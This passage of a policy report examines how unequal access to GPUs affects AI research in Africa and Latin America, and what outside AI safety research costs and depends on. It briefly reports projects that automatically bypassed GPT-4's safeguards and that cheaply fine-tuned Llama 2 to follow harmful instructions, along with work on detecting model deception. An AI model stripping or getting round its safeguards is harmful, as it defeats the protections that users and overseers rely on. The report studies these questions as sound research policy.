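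The project also depends on donors. IDRC's page mentions a partnership with USAID, the American aid agency, which the US government closed in 2025. The university says it will eventually maintain and replace the cluster as part of its ordinary computing cycle, and may charge industry partners. It has some experience sustaining shared computing, as ilifu has operated since 2015 and has more than 600 active users. But ilifu serves mainly astronomers and biologists, and the international radio telescope that South Africa is helping to build gives it a long-term purpose that an AI cluster may lack.

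If nobody replaces a cluster's hardware, it keeps running but becomes less useful. Manouan and colleagues list a national supercomputer in Côte d'Ivoire with 24 K80 GPUs and one in South Africa with 36 V100s, both chips several generations old. Some techniques that make current language models practical to run are slow on these chips or don't work at all.

### Building or renting

Manouan and colleagues argue that most African research groups should rent GPUs for now. They estimated costs for a team of four that needs eight GPUs, using a month-long contest in speech recognition for Kinyarwanda, a language of Rwanda, as a guide. A server with eight H100s costs $300,000 to $500,000. Each year, power and cooling add $10,000 to $30,000, support adds up to $50,000, and staff to run the server add $120,000 to $200,000. They estimate a total of about $800,000 to $1 million over three years and conclude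 that buying pays off only if the GPUs are busy more than 60–70% of the time.

That threshold depends on what renting costs, and the prices that Manouan and colleagues collected in December 2025 vary more than threefold.

| Provider | Price per H100 per hour | Renting eight H100s for three years at 70% use | Use above which buying is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thunder Compute | $1.99 | $293,000 | never |
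| Lambda | $2.99 | $440,000 | never |
| Amazon | $3.90 | $574,000 | at least 98% |
| Microsoft | $6.98 | $1,027,000 | 55–68% |

*The last two columns follow from the hourly prices and the three-year ownership cost of $800,000 to $1 million.*

For a small team, the case for renting is even stronger than Manouan and colleagues suggest, unless the team has to pay Microsoft's price. But much of the cost of owning is the salary of whoever runs the server. Without that salary, three years of ownership would cost about $330,000 to $740,000, and buying would become cheaper than renting from Amazon at somewhere between 41% and 90% use. One engineer can look after many servers, so a large shared cluster can spread the salary in a way that a team of four can't. Leaving out the salary also helps explain why owning looked so much cheaper in Khandelwal and colleagues' comparison, which compared the purchase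 price with five years of rent. Manouan and colleagues recommend renting for projects of up to six months, gradually adding local capacity over one to three years, and eventually pooling machines between countries, as the European Union does.

Tsado and Lee reach the opposite conclusion, but their calculation is doubtful. They estimate that $1 million in credits would give ten start-ups five hours a day on an A100 for two years, while the same money spent on local GPUs would give 15 start-ups ten hours a day for five years. Renting the roughly 274,000 GPU-hours in the second option would cost about $550,000 at $2 an hour, or almost exactly $1 million at Microsoft's listed price of $3.67, so buying local GPUs has no cost advantage at either price. Their points about local skills and about credits that run out within a few months are more convincing.

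Renting computing power has problems beyond the hourly price. Cloud companies generally want an international bank card, and Manouan and colleagues cite a World Bank finding that only 4.2% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had a credit card in 2021. Few providers accept mobile money, which is far more common. Prices are in dollars, so a fall in the naira or the cedi immediately raises the cost in local currency, and charges for moving data out of the cloud can add 20–40% to a monthly bill. Hardware buyers face problems too. GSMA notes that Ethiopia's high import taxes make equipment more expensive, while its limits on foreign exchange make cloud services harder to buy.

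In *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank study, Lokshin (2026) modelled the cost of producing computing power in 85 countries and found that it differed by only 12–20%. Hardware makes up about 90% of the cost, and GPUs sell at world prices, so cheap electricity helps little. The cost of borrowing matters more. If a local operator pays ten percentage points more for capital than a large Western cloud company, each GPU-hour costs about $0.29 more, roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest countries. Lokshin was studying whether poor countries could export computing, but the result is also encouraging for research clusters. A university that builds a cluster with a grant has no loan to repay, so it avoids the largest of these extra costs, and an African location does not in itself make computing very expensive.

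A cluster could still stand idle if it lacks skilled staff or users. Manouan and colleagues give this as a reason to be cautious about building, but they infer the risk from a shortage of engineers and don't document any idle machines. ITWeb Brainstorm's *Bringing AI to Africa* (2025) found little sign of AI work in African data centres that year, which could mean weak demand or a lack of suitable GPUs. The AISCA Foundation, a new charity that will give African researchers and developers time on GPUs, reports 306 applications from 22 countries on its waiting list, which suggests some demand. Joining the list is free, though, and the foundation's initial money came from Cassava Technologies, which sells computing. Hiring staff before the machines arrive would reduce the risk of idle clusters, as would starting small and expanding as use grows.

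What a country should build also depends on what it wants to do. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates that Brazil or Mexico could train a usable national language model, well short of the best available, for $8–14 million on H100s. A government could afford that, but it exceeds the entire budget of the Cape Town project. A cluster of Cape Town's size is better suited to hundreds of smaller experiments.

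Sharing machines across borders would avoid some of the cost of building them. Finland has offered to help South African researchers use Lumi, one of Europe's most powerful supercomputers, but the two countries had no agreement as of November, according to *Finland Offers South African Researchers a Route to Lumi Supercomputer* (Whitehead, 2026). Under such an arrangement, the owner would still control who gets time and when. Countries could instead pool their money and own a cluster jointly, an idea that speakers discussed at a Duke University meeting in early 2026. *Compute as Power* (Connerly, 2026), an account of the meeting, warns that without agreed rules the largest contributors could still decide who uses it.

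## What does the divide mean for who can do safety research?

AI safety research studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of this research involves checking what companies have built, so it matters whether anyone outside those companies has the means to do it. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* that the divide weakens this outside scrutiny.

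Their argument begins with who trains the biggest models. From a database of about 650 notable models, they selected the quarter that used the most compute for their time. Academic laboratories built about 65% of these in the early 2010s but about 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with more than a billion weights released in 2022, industry alone built 16 and academia alone built one. These figures are old, but Stanford HAI's count for 2025 shows that universities have not recovered.

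Companies have reasons to keep their models private, including trade secrets and fear of misuse, and a university can't examine a model that it can neither build nor obtain. Companies have some incentive to look for faults themselves, and they can watch how people use their products, which outsiders can't. Besiroglu and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because customers and regulators find the risks hard to judge, some of the harm falls on people who never bought the product, and companies can profit from being first to market. Academics, especially those with tenure, can also criticise a product at less risk to their jobs than company employees can. One researcher reportedly lost a job at Google for co-writing a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models.

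The evidence that industry is less open is weaker. Besiroglu and colleagues sampled 565 NeurIPS papers and checked whether code had been released for the 94 that presented a new model. All-academic teams had released theirs 81.4% of the time. A regression estimated that all-industry authorship multiplies the odds of release by 0.219, which implies a rate of about 49%. But 94 papers is a small sample, and the standard error implies that the all-industry rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 80%.

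Released code is also a poor measure of scrutiny, because researchers can test how a company's chatbot responds to dangerous requests without seeing its training code. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, lends GPUs to safety researchers, and one project listed in its *Compute Cluster* found a way to automatically bypass the safeguards of GPT-4 and other systems. The divide therefore matters more for some kinds of safety research than for others.

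### What different kinds of safety research cost

Conceptual and governance work needs little more than a laptop. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes one such project, in which economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying how rules and incentives could keep advanced AI systems under control. A researcher at a poor university can do this kind of work if someone pays for their time.

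Behavioural tests need more money, but usually no GPUs, because the researcher sends a model thousands of prompts through an API and examines the answers. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell much faster than that, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. At those rates, the price of a 10,000-question test would have fallen from $3,000 to $4. A 13-fold annual fall would have brought it down to about $64 over 18 months.

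A proper study usually compares several models and asks each question more than once. Asking five models 10,000 questions three times each produces 150,000 answers, which would cost $60 at the lowest of these prices, $1,500 at one cent an answer and $45,000 at the highest price. A few hundred to a few thousand dollars is therefore a realistic budget if the researcher uses the expensive models sparingly.

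However, Epoch AI's figures are for a fixed level of ability, and safety researchers usually want to test the newest models, which can cost far more. Longer tasks also cost more. An agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, may reread much of its earlier work at each step. If it takes 100 steps and reads 50,000 tokens (short pieces of text) each time, it reads 5 million tokens per attempt, which costs $5 at a price of $1 per million. Running 200 tasks five times each would then cost $5,000 for a single model. Discounts for repeated text would reduce this, but using a more expensive model could easily cancel out the savings.

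Interpretability research, which studies the calculations inside a model, requires access to the model's weights, and so does fine-tuning without restrictions. Fine-tuning can be cheap. Another project on the CAIS cluster spent a few hundred dollars to train Meta's Llama 2 to follow harmful instructions, after which the model refused less than 1% of them. Interpretability research on a mid-sized model is also affordable. Renting four H100s for 200 hours would cost about $2,400 at Lambda's price of $2.99 per GPU-hour.

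A full-time researcher would need more. Anthropic's fellowship for safety researchers provides about $15,000 a month for compute, according to Gravityer's *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI Safety Research*, a repost of the job advertisement. At Lambda's price, that is enough to rent about seven H100s continuously. Few of the academics in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey had close to that much compute.

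Training experiments on a company's own models are the hardest safety research for outsiders to do. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on cases similar to the test also improved the score, but the improvement did not carry over to separate audits. An outsider could try the same methods on an open-weight model, but only Anthropic can retrain Claude to test them.

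### How far open-weight models can help

Open-weight models are now good enough for much of this research. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on tests of cyber skills as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) also puts the best open models only months behind closed ones. A researcher who wants to know how deception arises in a capable model, for example, may not need the latest one.

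Many interpretability researchers were slow to move to stronger models. In *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and recorded the largest open-weight model used in each. In 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023, researchers studied only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%. Better open models existed, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that researchers avoided them partly because they were difficult to run. Some researchers may instead have preferred small models because they are easier to understand. Small models have also improved since 2024, so they are no longer necessarily weak.

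Size is still a serious obstacle to running the largest models. Their weights must fit in the GPUs' memory, and each weight normally takes up two bytes.

| Model | Weights | Memory needed | 80 GB GPUs needed | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 | $3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 | $6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | 11 | $33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 17 | $51 |

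*Minimum for loading the weights at two bytes each, with H100s at $2.99 an hour.*

Storing the weights less precisely can halve these numbers. But experiments need memory beyond the weights, and fine-tuning all of a model's weights needs several times as much. Renting enough GPUs for the 405-billion-weight model for 100 hours would cost at least $3,300. A funded group can pay that, but it also has to split the model across several machines, which many of the institutions in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey could not do.

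The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a publicly funded American service, removes most of this work. It keeps large open-weight models loaded on shared GPUs and lets researchers experiment on them remotely. A researcher writes a short program that specifies which of the model's internal values to read or change. NDIF's software, NNsight, sends the program to the computer that holds the model, runs it alongside the model's own calculations, and returns the results. In one demonstration, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues activated three neurons in a Llama model, and the model completed "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth".

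NDIF's *Get Started* describes its free access to Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models as open to the public, but *The Fabric* limits the publicly funded computers to people with an American affiliation or collaborator. A researcher in Nairobi may therefore need an American partner to use them, although anyone can install NNsight on their own machines. The service is also small. *Cracking open AI's black box* lists 32 GPUs, with eight H200s in one machine and four older A40s in each of six others.

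### Access that money can't buy

A university with unlimited GPUs still couldn't inspect the internals of Claude or GPT-6, because their developers don't release the weights. An ordinary API returns the model's answers but not the internal values that produced them. Outside researchers also lack access to companies' training records, unreleased models and internal monitoring systems, however much compute they have.

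Besiroglu and colleagues favour structured access, the controlled use of a private model on terms its developer sets. A developer could let approved researchers test a model before release, fine-tune it or examine some of its internal values while keeping the weights. NDIF presents NNsight as a tool for this, since researchers can use it to probe a model without holding its weights. NDIF has shown that the method works, but it hosts only open-weight models. Companies may not agree to offer the same access to their private models, as they may worry that detailed internal data would help a competitor copy the model.

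Companies have offered more limited access. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply to test the company's next models before release. Early access gives researchers time to find faults but doesn't necessarily let them see inside the model. OpenAI (2026) later announced a safety fellowship that runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Fellows receive a stipend, compute and API credits, but no access to internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. Anthropic's programme for outside researchers likewise gives no access to nonpublic or experimental models.

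### Support for safety researchers in late 2026

The companies' small credit programmes are the easiest to apply for. On 19 September 2026, Lavinda found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for outside researchers were taking applications or had a recurring cycle. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in non-renewable API credits and reviews applications every three months. The credits would pay for most simple behavioural tests but only a fifth of the agent study above. OpenAI particularly welcomes researchers with few resources, but they must live in a country where it sells API access. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, they also need an active research affiliation or a nonprofit's backing. That excludes many independent researchers, and those who qualify may still run into the authorization gap.

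Anthropic's programme is specifically for research on safety and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* says the company receives thousands of applications each month and reviews them monthly, so many applicants presumably get nothing.

Larger awards are harder to find. CAIS has a cluster of 256 A100s, which would be ample for nearly all the work described here. But as of 2025 it accepted new outside users only if they already had a safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. Under CAIS's current user guide, *Getting Started*, researchers apply through their principal investigator, the senior academic in charge of a project, so a student without a supervisor in the field has no obvious way to apply.

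AISI's Alignment Project, an international fund, awarded £27 million to 60 projects in its first round, an average of about £450,000 each. More than 800 people or groups applied, from 466 institutions in 42 countries, so about one in 13 succeeded. AISI had promised another round for the summer of 2026, but its web page *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

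Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) fills part of the gap by offering up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models. The credits are for Tinker, the company's own service for training models. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* also offered money and compute, but it gave priority to people who would work in person in San Francisco or Berlin, and applications closed on 31 October.

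### Can researchers stay independent?

Much of this support comes from the companies whose products safety researchers examine. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contributed. Outside experts reviewed the proposals, so the companies should have less influence over these grants than over the computing credits they give out themselves.

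A company can influence research without changing any results, because it chooses who receives its credits and the credits can be spent only on its own models. It can also cut off researchers' access. OpenAI's usage policies still apply to safety research, and people who receive a warning or lose access have no recourse except to appeal. Someone testing whether a model would help a user commit a crime could easily trigger a warning.

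The prospect of a job may influence researchers more than credits do. More than 40% of the first group of Anthropic fellows later joined the company full-time. This is probably good for safety work at Anthropic, but a fellow who hopes for a job there has a reason not to publish anything that would embarrass the company. This doesn't show that credits have changed any findings. A university in a rich country could usually replace a thousand dollars in credits, but a poorer university might not be able to.

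Relying on companies for access is more troubling, because nobody else can provide it. Besiroglu and colleagues suggest common rules for structured access, possibly set by NAIRR, and audits in which an outside body checks a developer's safety claims. Both would work better if the company did not choose its own examiners.

Companies also influence the research of people they never funded. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and between 2019 and 2021 the number of NeurIPS papers that studied it more than tripled, to 65. Academics who depend on open-weight models can study only the models that companies release, which may not include the ones that most need checking.

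### Safety research in Latin America and Africa

Latin America has people who want to do safety research but few places to make a career of it. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub has a couple of hundred members, runs courses and offers a six-month scholarship with a stipend and a mentor. Its members have published work on whether a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing, and on using debates between models to supervise them. Much of this work began at short hackathons. The region seems to have no permanent university laboratory for technical safety research, and two of its best-known training programmes have closed. Researchers there lack senior colleagues and steady funding at least as much as they lack GPUs.

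Researchers outside wealthy institutions and countries also have advantages in safety research. Models' safeguards often work less well in languages with little training data, and native speakers are best placed to find the failures. MiJaBench, a test in English and Portuguese from the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil, found that whether a model refuses a harmful request can depend heavily on which minority group the request targets. Building such a test takes careful writing and local knowledge far more than compute.

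Published accounts by African safety researchers are much harder to find, so their position must be inferred from conditions in African AI research generally. Researchers should be able to run behavioural tests in African languages on an ordinary laptop, and free credits may help those without an international bank card. Work on large open-weight models will be difficult for the many who have no dependable GPU, particularly if NDIF requires an American partner. The planned Cape Town cluster could help, though it is not reserved for safety research.

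### Would more compute also speed up AI?

Giving researchers more compute can also help make AI more capable, which some people in the field consider dangerous if safety work doesn't keep up. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore want public programmes to favour research that industry is likely to neglect, including interpretability, security and robustness (how reliably a model behaves in unusual conditions). They would also support models for needs such as neglected tropical diseases, and exploratory research that could lead to "new paradigms in AI". Supporting exploratory research sits uneasily with the concern about capabilities, since a new paradigm could advance them more than anything else on the list.

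Projects are difficult to sort by topic. Understanding a model's internals better could help a developer remove a dangerous flaw or make the model more capable. The Llama 2 project warned policymakers that safeguards are easy to remove, but it also showed other people that they could remove them for a few hundred dollars. Thinking Machines Lab wants researchers to test whether training can improve defensive cyber skills, such as detecting attacks, more than offensive ones. It expects some skills to favour defenders, but this is still a hypothesis.

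The worry is less pressing because the amounts of compute are small. Renting 256 A100s for a year at Google's $1.57 an hour would cost about $3.5 million, less than half the lowest estimate for a Brazilian or Mexican national model. A cluster of that size won't produce a leading model, but researchers could use it to develop a new training method that companies then use on a much larger scale, so some screening of projects makes sense.

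Strict screening, however, can put researchers outside rich countries at a disadvantage, because funders tend to trust people with a record in safety research, and most of those people work in rich countries. For small grants of API credits, screening out capabilities research also achieves little, because anyone with a bank card can buy the same access.
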